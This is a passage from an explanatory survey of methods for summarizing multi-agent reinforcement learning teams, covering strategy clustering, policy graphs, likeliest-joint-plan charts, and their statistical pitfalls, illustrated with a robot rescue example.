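The best recent evidence that such clusters reflect real differences in strategy comes from research on adapting to partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent for a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Its method is almost the same as that of Pandya and colleagues. It learns strategy vectors from recordings, clusters them with k-means, and picks the number of clusters by silhouette analysis. During a game, TALENTS uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action, then acts on the cluster that has recently predicted best. In a study with 119 people, it scored significantly higher than two other agents, which suggests that the clusters do distinguish between partners. In tests with simulated partners, it did worse than a simpler agent on one kitchen layout,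 where the division of labor was already obvious.

TALENTS can also switch clusters mid-game. When researchers swapped its partner halfway through, a version that assumed one fixed strategy never caught up. Any method that gives a whole run a single label makes the same assumption. If a rescue team changes its division of work when the fire spreads, its run falls between two clusters and may represent neither.

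Clustering shorter pieces avoids this. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) cuts the recordings of a single robot into segments, clusters them, and links them in the order they occur. In its study, 16 of 18 participants preferred the result to a video browser, and participants reached similar decisions with less effort. But by default the display hides any branch that the robot follows less than 2% of the time. The study used 60 recordings per task, so a branch that the robot followed only once (1.7%) would be hidden.

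*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces clustering with a language model. The model summarizes each trajectory, then reads a batch of summaries and looks for shared strategies, consistent mistakes and new behavior, citing the runs that support each point. This method doesn't require a measure of distance between runs, and it describes each group. But the model can't find patterns in details that its summaries leave out, and the list of patterns doesn't give reliable frequencies unless someone counts the runs.

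### Dividing the budget between common and rare strategies

Once the runs are in groups, someone has to decide how many clips each group gets. For the rescue team, with five clips and three strategies, four simple rules give very different summaries:

| Rule | Ground robot 1 fights fire (80%) | Ground robot 2 (15%) | Aerial robot (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest joint range | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| In proportion to frequency | 4 | 1 | 0 |
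| As equal as possible | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One each, the rest by frequency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Another option is to multiply the joint range by how often the strategy occurs. This gives 16 points for ground robot 1, 3 for ground robot 2 and 2.5 for the aerial robot, which reverses the original ranking. The product is a sensible measure of how much is at stake in an average mission, but a poor one if losing the aerial robot even once would be unacceptable.

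The best rule for choosing clips depends on what the viewer wants the summary for. Showing strategies in proportion to how often they occur suits forecasting, but someone joining the team needs a clip of every strategy. For someone who wants to improve the team, Bauer and colleagues offer some evidence for showing common problems. They retrained robots with 30 extra demonstrations aimed at a single weakness and concluded that this helps only when it addresses the most frequent failure. But they were trying to raise the success rate, and an investigator checking for dangerous behavior would have good reason to devote most of the summary to rare clusters.

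Showing one clip of each strategy and allotting the rest by frequency is a reasonable default, as long as every clip is labeled with a count, such as "5 of 100 missions". Without the count, the viewer would take the aerial robot's single clip to stand for a fifth of the missions. The count gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, since 5 in 100 is compatible with a rate from about 2% to 11%.

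It can also be unclear whether a very small cluster is a strategy at all, the same dilemma that Semoglou and colleagues describe for silhouette averages. One check is to record more missions and see whether the cluster reappears, but this can take many recordings. If the team uses a strategy 2% of the time, it takes 149 missions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Within each cluster, the scores from the earlier sections can be used to select moments. If the team's strategies split at a recognizable point, it makes sense to start each strategy's first clip there, so that the viewer sees the same situation lead to different plans. Any further clips can show the states with the largest joint range or interaction term in that cluster. None of these studies tested such a combination on viewers.

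The rescue team has 18 possible plans if its tasks finish one at a time, so five clips are too few to show every plan. Grouping the plans by who fights the fire leaves three groups, and grouping them by the full division of work leaves six. Neither grouping shows the order in which the team completes its tasks, and grouping by order would not show who does what.

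## Building a graph of behavior from chosen features

The rescue team's 18 plans share many situations. In every plan, for example, both ground robots end up at the obstacle together. A *policy graph* merges each group of similar moments from all the recordings into one node, and arrows between nodes show the actions that lead from one to another. It can cover many plans at once and show how often each action occurs. Whether it also shows who coordinates with whom depends on which moments count as similar.

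### From recordings to a graph

Building a policy graph takes three steps:

1. Choose the predicates. A predicate is a feature of a state with only a few possible values, such as "victim detected" or "partner at the obstacle".
2. Map each recorded state to an *abstract state*, the group of all states that agree on every predicate.
3. Count how often each action leads from one abstract state to another, and divide by the number of visits.

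If N(s) is the number of recorded steps that start in abstract state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those in which the agent takes action a and arrives in s′, the estimated probability is

P(a, s′ | s) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s)

Every nonzero probability becomes an arrow in the graph. The method needs no rewards, action values or access to the agent's network. *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library that builds such graphs from recorded runs.

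Suppose a ground robot spends 50 recorded steps at the obstacle. In 20 of them its partner is there too, and the robot pushes every time. In the other 30 it is alone, and it waits. If the only predicate is "at the obstacle", the graph shows the robot pushing 40% of the time and waiting 60%, which looks like indecision. Adding the predicate "partner at the obstacle" splits the node in two. The robot always pushes in one and always waits in the other, so the graph now shows that its action depends on whether its partner is there.

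A policy graph also has no memory beyond its predicates. Suppose the team rescues the victim first in half of its missions and clears the obstacle first in the other half. It always crosses the same corridor between the two tasks. If no predicate records which tasks are complete, the corridor is a single node with arrows toward both tasks. The graph then contains a path on which the team rescues the victim, crosses the corridor and rescues the victim again. A "victim rescued" predicate would remove that path.

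### Grouping states automatically

A program can also form the groups. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *abstract policy graphs* for single agents that always take the same action in a given state. Their algorithm first groups states by the action the agent takes. It then repeatedly splits a group on whichever yes-or-no feature makes the most difference to the expected return, according to the score

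(average value when the feature is 0 − average value when it is 1) × √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states that have each value of the feature. If the averages are 4 and 10 and the feature is present half the time, the absolute value of the score is 3. Splitting stops when every feature scores below a threshold.

Topin and Veloso tested this on made-up manufacturing tasks in which the agent must make some items before it can make others. As the number of possible items rose, the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion, but the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items. In tasks with random outcomes, the graphs' predictions of the agent's actions became steadily less accurate further ahead, partly because each node averages over states that lead to different later states.

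Grouping situations by value could hide coordination in a team. For example, a robot may wait because its partner hasn't arrived or because its battery is charging. If both situations have the same expected reward, this method would group them together.

The nodes of an abstract policy graph also have no labels in words. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues address this in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023) with a single-agent method called CAPS, which needs fewer than 500 recorded steps. A decision tree learns to tell the recorded data from artificial points scattered evenly among them, and its branches mark off regions where real data are dense. Each region becomes a node. Cutting the tree higher gives a smaller graph, and CAPS can choose the height automatically by weighing accuracy against graph size. It then labels each node using user-written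 predicates, such as "car moves right", and highlights critical states.

In a user study, people with a CAPS graph correctly identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. The competing graphs had no comparable labels, so much of this difference may come from CAPS's labels rather than its grouping.

### The Overcooked kitchen

Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, applied hand-chosen predicates to a team in Overcooked, the cooking game from the previous section. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to a delivery point. Both receive the same reward, regardless of who does the work.

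Each graph describes one cook and treats the partner as part of the situation. (A graph can also use the joint state of all the agents, as the next section explains.) There are ten predicates:

- what the cook is holding (5 values)
- what the partner is holding (5)
- the state of the pot (4)
- the next action needed to reach the nearest onion, tomato, dish, pot, delivery point and soup (6 values for each of the six)
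- the compass direction of the partner (8)

Together, the chosen features allow 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800 abstract states. For each kitchen layout, Domènech i Vila and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of 400 steps, or 600,000 steps. Even if every step had reached a new abstract state, the recordings for a layout would have covered only 1.6% of these states.

They built graphs from four sets of predicates to find out how much the partner's features matter. The table shows how many abstract states each set allows and how many appeared in the graphs for three of the five layouts.

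| Features | Possible | Simple | Random0 | Random1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's own view only | 933,120 | 475 | 1,793 | 2,663 |
| Plus partner's held object | 4,665,600 | 884 | 3,089 | 5,016 |
| Plus partner's location | 7,464,960 | 1,045 | 2,696 | 5,256 |
| Plus both | 37,324,800 | 1,734 | 4,392 | 8,566 |

The largest graph has only 0.02% of the possible abstract states, because most combinations of features can't occur or never come up in play. But its 8,566 nodes are still far too many to look at, so Domènech i Vila and colleagues also wrote algorithms for answering three kinds of question from the graph.

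A graph can show what the cook will do in a certain kind of situation. In one graph, a cook holding soup at the delivery point has a 94% chance of delivering it. A graph can also show when the cook takes a certain action. For "interact", which covers picking things up, putting them down and delivering, the answer was a list of 159 abstract states. A short rule that covered most of them would be more useful, and the researchers suggest looking for one.

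The third question is why the cook did not take a different action. The algorithm finds similar abstract states in which the cook does take that action, then lists the differences. In one example, a cook holding a dish goes left, but would go up if the nearest soup were above it. Domènech i Vila and colleagues acknowledge that such a list can help someone form an explanation but is arguably not an explanation itself.

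### Letting the graph play

Answers drawn from a graph can be fluent but wrong about the agent. To test the graph, Domènech i Vila and colleagues built *surrogate agents* that choose their actions from it. If the current abstract state is missing from the graph, the surrogate uses a state in the graph that differs in a single predicate. If no such state exists, it acts at random.

The researchers made two kinds of graph. A *greedy* graph keeps only the most common action in each abstract state, while a *stochastic* graph keeps the probabilities of all the actions. Combining the two kinds with four feature sets and five layouts gave 40 surrogates, which they ran on 500 test seeds (starting numbers that fix the game's randomness).

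| Layout | What the kitchen requires | Original reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Sharing a cramped room | 388 | Greedy surrogates beat the original; stochastic ones did not |
| Unident_s | Nothing, as each cook can make soup alone | 758 | Same as Simple |
| Random1 | Not blocking narrow corridors | 266 | Greedy surrogates failed; stochastic ones almost matched the original |
| Random3 | Not blocking corridors around a long counter | 63 | Partner's location improved both kinds |
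| Random0 | Passing items over a counter | 395 | Good results required the partner's location |

The failures in Random1 show the danger of keeping only the most common action. Suppose two cooks meet in a corridor, and the original cook tries to push past 70% of the time and steps back 30%. The original soon gets free, but a greedy surrogate always pushes, so it could stay stuck until the episode ends. Domènech i Vila and colleagues recommend stochastic graphs for explanations because these graphs reproduce the original's behavior more consistently.

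In Random0, a wall of counters divides the kitchen, and neither cook can reach everything needed for a soup. When the features included the partner's held object but not its location, the greedy surrogate spent 30.6% of its steps in abstract states missing from the graph. There were only 37 such states, so the surrogate was probably stuck in a few of them. Adding the location reduced the share of steps to 0.3% or less.

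### What a matching score proves

If a surrogate scores as well as the original, the graph contains enough information to play the game, but the two may still play differently. Domènech i Vila and colleagues also describe an earlier single-agent test in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The original succeeded in 78.65% of runs and the surrogate in 78.16%, but the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26.

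Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, argue that when a surrogate outscores the original agent, the graph may have captured a different policy. In one state from the kitchen study, the original cook is holding a dish and faces a pile of onions. It tries to pick up an onion 20% of the time, which has no effect because its hands are full, and the other 80% of the time it moves on. A greedy graph drops the wasted action, so the surrogate is faster, but someone who read only that graph would not learn about the original cook's habit.

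The test is even weaker for a team, because its agents share rewards. In their follow-up study, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues paired an agent trained to imitate human players with an agent trained to cooperate with it. In Unident_s, the imitator did all the work and its partner behaved almost randomly. When a surrogate replaced that partner, the team still scored within 14 points of its original 102, so the partner's graph could have been badly wrong without changing the score much.

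A low score is usually more informative because it suggests that the graph lacks something the agent relies on. A more direct test would be to set aside some recordings and check how often the graph predicts each agent's next action, with separate results for moments when the agents interact.

### Choosing the features

Adding features does not always improve the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured this using entropy, which is higher when an outcome is harder to predict. They calculated it separately for the agent's next action and for the abstract state that follows. The table shows their results for the agent trained with the human imitator in Random0, where the original pair averaged 108 points.

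| Features | Action entropy (bits) | Next-state entropy (bits) | Score with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's own view only | 1.70 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Plus partner's held object | 1.57 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Plus partner's location | 1.65 | 0.79 | 109 |
| Plus both | 1.49 | 0.91 | 117 |

(The paper reports differences from the original score, and its formula gives them the opposite sign. But two of the differences equal the entire original score, which makes sense only if those surrogates scored zero.)

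Adding the partner's held object and location makes the cook's actions easier to predict but the next abstract state harder to predict, because there are more states to tell apart. The held object reduces action entropy more than the partner's location does, but only the location prevents the surrogate from failing. Entropy averages over every step, so a feature that matters at a few decisive moments has little effect on it.

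Location matters more for some agents in this kitchen than for others. For an agent trained alongside another learning agent, the surrogates lost only 3% to 5% of the original score with any of the four feature sets. These surrogates sampled their actions from the graph's probabilities, which may have helped them avoid getting stuck as the greedy surrogate did in the first study.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example of how entropy can be misleading. An agent at a traffic light goes up on green, goes left on yellow, and picks left, right or down at random on red. Going up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red, and nothing else affects the reward. One graph separates green from the other colors, and another separates red from the other colors. The second has lower action entropy, but it merges green with yellow, so it doesn't show the one decision that earns a reward.

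Detailed graphs also need more data. If a cook takes the same action on all five recorded visits to an abstract state, the true probability of that action could still be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). Missing states were less of a problem in the kitchen study than one might expect with 37 million possible states. With all ten predicates, the surrogates spent at most 3.2% of their steps in abstract states missing from the graph, although this was with 1,500 episodes and only one partner.

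Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend keeping the full recordings, so that someone can change the predicates later without rerunning the agents. For a team, it makes sense to start with features of the task, then add features of each partner and check whether the action probabilities change. If a robot pushes 40% of the time overall but 100% of the time when its partner is present, the partner's presence belongs in the graph. The probabilities should be compared in individual states, because an average over all states could hide the change.

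### Finding moments with the graph

A policy graph can also help select moments for clips. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues list goals that the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and use the graph to calculate the probability that the agent will achieve each goal from each abstract state. They call this probability an *intention*. If the agent has an 80% chance of reaching the delivery point with soup and a 90% chance of delivering it once there, that path contributes 0.72 to the intention, which is the sum over all paths.

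In one run in Random0, all of these probabilities stayed low from about step 200 to step 280. Both pots held finished soup, but the cook had no dish, and its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of a dish. Later the cook held a soup near the delivery point but kept turning back to an onion on the counter, a situation missing from the graph.

The first of these moments is easy to miss with a score based on one agent's action values. While the cook waits for a dish, nothing it does makes much difference, so the range of its action values is small. The team still has a lot to gain, because the partner could pass a dish. The researchers found that cause by examining the states where the probabilities were low, since the graph didn't show it.

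The method depends on a good list of goals. One cook in Random0 could not reach the pot or the delivery point, so none of the listed goals applied to it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding goals such as placing an onion on the counter, which helps a teammate.

### Larger teams and newer applications

Adding a second partner's held object and location to the features would multiply the number of possible abstract states by 40, to about 1.5 billion. A larger team therefore needs coarser features, such as whether any partner is at the counter, or a separate graph for each agent.

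*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) uses a separate graph for each traffic light to find faulty or hijacked lights in simulated grids of 25 and 100 intersections, where each light is an agent. A clustering algorithm sorts the observations of all the lights into eight groups, and each node combines one of these groups with an action. Because all the graphs use the same eight groups, a program can compare them and look for unusual ones, such as the very small graph of a light that always shows the same signal.

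Murimi measured how often the method ranks a randomly chosen faulty light as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. In the grid of 25 lights, where attackers made a tenth of the lights aim for the same signal, combining the graphs with simple statistics such as average reward achieved 92%. In the grid of 100, a version that also used data on how the lights communicate reached 98% against the same attack. The first result depends on only two or three faulty lights, and the tests don't separate the graphs' contribution from that of the simple statistics.

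This approach could help choose which of 100 agents to show a viewer, but its eight groups have no verbal labels. The graphs also lack an explicit feature for what neighboring lights are doing, so two lights that follow the same faulty plan appear as two separate oddities.

Other recent work studies single agents in more realistic settings. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the goal-based method to self-driving cars and suggests that the method could help a car predict what pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles will do.

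## Extracting the likeliest joint plan from a graph

A separate graph for each agent leaves the viewer to work out how the agents' behavior fits together. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues instead built one graph for the whole team, searched it for the most probable path, and showed viewers only the tasks that the team completes along that path. The method treats the team as having a single joint policy. Boggess describes the graph as an adaptation of the one Topin and Veloso designed for single agents.

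### One graph for the whole team

Each node in the graph is a *joint abstract state*, which lists the value of every predicate for every robot. In the rescue team, each robot has six predicates, which record whether it has detected the victim, the obstacle and the fire, and whether it has completed the corresponding task for each. Three robots with six yes-or-no predicates each allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 joint abstract states, but only 63 occurred when the trained team ran, with 577 transitions between them. A transition consists of a state, a joint action and the next state, so two nodes can have several arrows between them.

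As with other policy graphs, the probabilities come from counting transitions in the recordings. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Standard route-finding algorithms add up lengths instead of multiplying, so Boggess and colleagues give each transition the length

−log T(s, a, s′)

where T(s, a, s′) is its probability. The path with the smallest total length then has the largest product. Because a probability is never above 1, no length is negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. The algorithm finds the shortest path as follows:

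1. Give the starting state a total of 0 and every other state a total of infinity.
2. Among the unfinished states, take the one with the smallest total and mark it as finished.
3. For each arrow leaving that state, add the arrow's length to the state's total. If the sum is smaller than the total at the other end of the arrow, replace that total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the goal state is finished, then trace the path back to the start.

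Suppose the team begins by rescuing the victim in 60% of its missions and by clearing the obstacle in the other 40%. After a rescue, it finishes the mission directly half the time and takes one of several detours otherwise. After clearing the obstacle, it finishes directly 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the direct path through the rescue has a length of 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20, or a probability of 30%. The direct path through the obstacle has a length of 0.92 + 0.11 = 1.02 after rounding, or a probability of 36%. The algorithm therefore chooses the path that starts with the obstacle. A program that followed the most common arrow from each state would have started with the rescue.

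### From the path to a chart

The most probable path for the rescue team has eight states. Boggess and colleagues go through them in order and keep only those in which a robot completes a task. The result is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each time the team completes something:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial robot | Victim | – | Fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | Obstacle | – |
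| Ground robot 2 | Victim | Obstacle | – |

Robots that work together have the same task in the same column, because they complete it at the same step. The chart shows the order of all three tasks, although no robot took part in all of them. Its columns don't show duration, so T1 and T2 could be two or twenty steps apart.

This method shows only the moments when a task is completed, without scoring their importance. The chart therefore includes completions where little was at stake and leaves out events such as a near collision between two robots or a robot's long wait for its partner. By choosing the predicates, the user decides in advance what kinds of moments matter.

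The completion predicates don't quite work as the 2022 paper describes them. For the chart, each predicate has to be true only at the step when the robot finishes the task, or every later column would repeat it. But the search needs a goal state in which all the tasks are complete, so the states have to retain earlier completions. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) meets both requirements by keeping a lasting record in each state of who has completed what, and labeling the state with only the new completions. Implementations of the chart should do the same, and the examples below assume it.

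### Larger teams

Boggess and colleagues applied the method to the rescue task, to robots that deliver items in a warehouse, and to agents that forage for food on a grid. The table shows six of the nine cases they report.

| Task (agents) | States in graph | Transitions | States on path | Columns in chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue (3) | 63 | 577 | 8 | 3 |
| Rescue (4) | 732 | 5,048 | 23 | 4 |
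| Rescue (5) | 839 | 4,985 | 24 | 4 |
| Warehouse (4) | 16 | 387 | 5 | 1 |
| Warehouse (19) | 114 | 1,500 | 15 | 2 |
| Foraging (9) | 482 | 5,841 | 13 | 2 |

(The paper's table lists two columns for the three-robot rescue, but its worked example has three.)

Every summary took less than a second on a laptop. The size of the graph depends on which predicates the user chooses and how varied the team's behavior is, as well as on the number of agents. For example, the warehouse with 19 robots produced a smaller graph than the rescue task with four.

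The amount of recorded behavior also limits how reliable the graph's probabilities are. Boggess and colleagues evaluated each team for at most 10,000 steps. If these are individual time steps, the transitions in the graph for four rescue robots occurred at most twice each on average. The search is fast, but many of the probabilities it uses would come from one or two observations.

### What the probabilities include

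The graph's probabilities show what a team is most likely to do only if they include how often its policy chooses each joint action. It isn't clear whether they do, because the 2022 paper computes them by "frequency counting" without specifying the divisor. Dividing by N(s), the number of visits to state s, includes the policy's choices, as in the policy graphs of the previous section. Dividing by N(s, a), the number of visits in which the team took joint action a, measures only what tends to happen after that action. The 2023 paper builds its graph by the 2022 method and defines T as a distribution over next states for each state and joint action, which implies division by N(s, a).

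The difference can reverse the result. Suppose the recordings contain 100 visits to a state in which two robots stand beside a crate. The robots lift the crate together on 99 visits, succeeding on 90 and dropping it on 9. On the remaining visit, one robot wanders off.

| What happened | Count | Divided by N(s) | Divided by N(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift together, succeed | 90 | 90% | 91% |
| Lift together, drop the crate | 9 | 9% | 9% |
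| One robot wanders off | 1 | 1% | 100% |

Dividing by N(s, a) gives the rarest event a probability of 100% and therefore a length of zero. The same happens to any joint action that occurs only once in a state, and large teams have many of these. The search would tend to string together the team's rarest moments. Boggess and colleagues describe their result as the most probable sequence of behavior under the policy, so dividing by N(s) is the sensible choice. Topin and Veloso didn't face this problem because their agent always takes the same action in a given state.

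Even then, irrelevant actions can distort the probabilities. Suppose two robots are certain to complete a rescue at the next step while a third moves in one of four directions or waits, all with equal probability. The graph has five transitions to the same state, each with a probability of 20%. With four such extra robots, there are 625 transitions, each with a probability of 0.16%. The search uses only one of them, so it greatly underestimates the probability of the rescue. Since the chart doesn't show actions, it would be better to add up the counts for all joint actions that lead from one state to another before converting them to probabilities.

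Waiting causes a similar distortion. While the robots cross an open floor, their predicates might all stay the same for about ten steps. If the chance of leaving that abstract state is 10% at each step, the path's probability falls to a tenth, even though the team always gets across. Plans with long walks or long waits therefore look less likely than they are. The published algorithm doesn't correct for this, but a user could discard the steps that begin and end in the same abstract state before computing the probabilities.

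### A likeliest plan that never happened

Boggess and colleagues call the graph "sound" because every transition with a probability above zero occurred at least once in the recordings. They call the chart sound too, because it comes from a path through a sound graph. This guarantees that each step of the path happened at some point, but not that all the steps ever happened in the same mission.

As in the earlier corridor example, the graph can join parts of different runs. If one run goes from state A through state M to state B, and another from C through M to D, the graph also contains the path A–M–D, which neither run followed. If M were a single joint state and the policy had no memory, A–M–D would be possible, because how the team reached M could not affect what it did next. *RewardFlow* (2026) deliberately lets paths continue from one run into another at shared states, so that credit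 for a success can spread more widely. But an abstract state usually covers many joint states. The team might always arrive from A with its robots in one part of the grid and go on to B, and always arrive from C with them in another part and go on to D, in which case it would never follow A–M–D.

The search can even select an invented path. Suppose the aerial robot and ground robot 2 always rescue the victim, and the two ground robots always clear the obstacle. In 40% of missions, the team rescues the victim, then clears the obstacle, and ground robot 1 fights the fire. In the other 60%, the team clears the obstacle, then rescues the victim, and the aerial robot fights the fire. The 60% group splits evenly between two routes with different abstract states, because a ground robot detects the fire early on one of them. After two tasks, all missions reach the same abstract state, in which the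 same robots have completed the same tasks and no robot is next to the fire.

| Path through the graph | Probability in the graph | Share of missions |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, obstacle, then aerial robot at fire | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 0% |
| Obstacle, victim, then aerial robot at fire (each route) | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 30% |
| Victim, obstacle, then ground robot 1 at fire | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 40% |
| Obstacle, victim, then ground robot 1 at fire (each route) | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | 0% |

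The most probable path is a plan that the team never follows. It is also the plan in the chart that Boggess and colleagues published. These frequencies are made up, so they don't show that the published chart is wrong, but a viewer couldn't tell from the chart whether the team had ever carried out the plan.

Coarser predicates make such joins more common because each node covers more situations. The 2023 version drops the detection predicates and records only completed tasks. Its graph for three rescue robots has 28 states and 127 transitions, compared with 63 and 577 in the earlier version.

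A simple safeguard is to search the recordings for a mission that matches the chart. If none does, the user can split the node where the runs join by adding a predicate, such as which task the team completed last, and search again. Engineers who verify software and hardware use a similar procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. They check whether a path through a simplified model exists in the real system and add detail to the model if it doesn't.

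### When the likeliest path is rare

The most probable path can have a low probability even if it is real. The path for four rescue robots has 23 states and 22 transitions. If each transition had a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole path would be 0.9²², or about 10%. For the path to describe half of the missions, the transitions would need an average probability of about 97%. Boggess and colleagues don't report the probabilities of their paths, and the 2022 chart doesn't show one, so a viewer might easily assume that the path is what the team usually does.

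A path with a low probability may still represent a common plan, because many paths can lead to the same chart. For example, two missions in which the same robots complete the same tasks in the same order follow different paths if one robot detects the fire a step earlier in one of them. Because the search compares single paths, it can choose a plan that the team always carries out in the same way over a more common plan that the team carries out in many slightly different ways. This happened in the example used to explain Dijkstra's algorithm, where the chosen path began with the obstacle although 60% of the missions began with the rescue.

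*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes the same difficulty in probabilistic model checking, where a program tests whether a system meets a guarantee such as delivering 99% of messages. Single paths that break the guarantee often have very low probabilities, and the most likely ones sometimes don't represent the most likely kind of failure. The paper proposes grouping paths and comparing the groups' total probabilities.

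For a team, the natural way to group missions is by chart. Someone could make a chart for every recorded mission, then show the most common chart with its count, such as "31 of 100 missions". This requires no graph, search or transition probabilities, and it can't produce a plan that never happened. In the invented-plan example, it would show the plan that the team follows 60% of the time.

Counting diagrams can identify a team's likeliest plan only if some diagrams repeat. In their 2025 study of teams whose members act separately, Boggess and colleagues diagrammed who did which tasks in each run, and in what order. For nine rescue robots with seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Showing any one of them as the likeliest plan would have been misleading, but counting them would at least reveal that no single plan was typical of that team.

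### Charts against animations

In 2022, Boggess and colleagues tested the charts on 116 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant answered two questions using charts and two using animations, with a bonus for correct answers. Everyone got the same four questions, but the pair that came with charts was chosen at random. Participants got an average of 1.8 out of 2 right with charts and 0.9 with animations.

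The reported statistics seem to treat the 464 answers as if each came from a different person, which overstates the precision. The difference is still too large to be due to chance. Even under the least favorable assumption about how each person's two scores are related, the published averages and standard deviations give a t-statistic of about 9.7, and values above 2 are usually significant.

The study took the idea of using animations from HIGHLIGHTS, but its animations showed the same most probable path as the charts, not clips selected by importance. It therefore compared two ways of presenting one selection, and it can't show whether task completions are a better choice than moments with a large joint range.

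The questions also suited the charts. One sample question was which robots are required to remove an obstacle, with every combination of three robots offered as an answer. Someone with the chart only has to find the word "obstacle" and read off the rows, while someone watching the animation has to spot the right moment and remember which robots were there. Asking what the team does if one robot is late, or how often it follows a different plan, would be a harder test.

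The word "required" in that question is also a problem, because a chart shows which agents did a task in one plan, not which ones had to. In the rescue team's chart, ground robot 2 helps with the victim, but ground robot 1 could have helped instead. Someone who used the chart to answer a similar question about the rescue would wrongly conclude that ground robot 2 was required.

Participants also rated both formats on seven qualities, including how well they understood the team and how much they trusted it. Charts rated significantly higher only on completeness. On average, participants rated the animations at least as highly as the charts for understanding, although they answered only about half as many questions correctly with the animations. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people like to see the robots move and complete their tasks.

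### Asking about other plans

The graph contains much more than its most probable path, and Boggess and colleagues also used it to answer questions. For example, to explain when the aerial robot rescues the victim, their algorithm divides the joint abstract states into those where the robot can take that action and those where it can't. It then finds the shortest combination of predicates that separates the two groups and puts it into a sentence.

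A direct extension of the single-agent method gave a poor explanation: the aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. This happens to fit the recordings but leaves out the cooperation. The improved version considers only the robots and predicates relevant to the task. In its explanation, the aerial robot and either ground robot must detect the victim. This corrects the impression from the chart that rescuing the victim is ground robot 2's job.

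The filter also makes the calculation feasible. The number of combinations grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of predicates, so cutting the predicates from 18 to 6 reduces the combinations from about 387 million to 729. With the filter, the method answered this type of question in less than four seconds even for the 19-robot warehouse, but without it, the method failed to finish within an hour for four or more rescue robots.

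In the same study, participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations significantly higher on all seven qualities. However, the user has to specify in advance which robots a task requires, so some of the information about cooperation in the explanations comes from the user.

The 2023 method lets a user propose a whole plan and ask why the team doesn't follow it. The user lists some tasks in order and the robots that should do them. A program searches the graph for any path that fits. If there is none, the program runs the team up to ten more times, starting from situations that match the plan as far as possible, in case the recordings missed something. If it still finds no match, it explains each point where the plan fails, such as a robot that needs help with the victim.

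Boggess and colleagues tested these explanations on 88 people, who had to judge whether a new plan would work. On average, they got 3.1 of 4 questions right with these explanations and 0.6 with those from an adapted single-agent method. Much of this gap may come from the adapted method explaining only the first failure in a plan. In the published example, nobody could answer correctly without also knowing about the next failure.

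When the search finds a path, the program tells the user that the team can follow the plan. The paper's proof of this again assumes that a path made of observed transitions must be a possible run. In the invented-plan example, the program would wrongly answer yes to a user who asked whether the aerial robot can fight the fire after the team rescues the victim and then clears the obstacle. The program could catch this error because it keeps the actual joint states behind each abstract one. It could restart the team from a joint state that followed a rescue and then a cleared obstacle, and check which robot goes to the fire. Boggess and colleagues use such extra runs only when the first search finds no path.

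## Summarizing teams whose members act separately

Charting a team's most likely joint plan requires a record of the whole team at every step, which robots that act separately may not produce. Each robot records only its own observations, actions and rewards, and step 40 in one robot's record may not be the same moment as step 40 in another's.

### Why a single timeline misleads

Clock times help only if the clocks agree. Suppose the aerial robot records finishing a survey at 10:04 and a ground robot records delivering supplies at 10:05, but the ground robot's clock is two minutes fast. Sorting the records by time puts the survey first, although the delivery happened at 10:03. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport points out in the mathematics magazine Plus that real clocks may be inaccurate or out of step with each other.

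A timeline can mislead even if every time on it is right. If one robot finishes a minute before another, a viewer may think the second was waiting for the first, when the order could easily be reversed in the next mission. Some tasks also overlap, such as fighting a long fire and making a short rescue. Schuster, Schade and van Zelst (2021) note in *Visualizing Trace Variants From Partially Ordered Event Data* that a simple sequence can't represent overlapping activities when both their start and finish times matter.

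Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clocks. One event comes before another in any of these cases:

- The same process (here, the same robot) carries out both, in that order.
- The first event is the sending of a message and the second is its arrival.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second.

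If none of these applies in either direction, the two events are left unordered. An order that leaves some pairs of events unordered is called *partial*, while a timeline is a *total* order, which puts every pair in sequence. A partial order must still be consistent, so if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C, and no event comes before itself.

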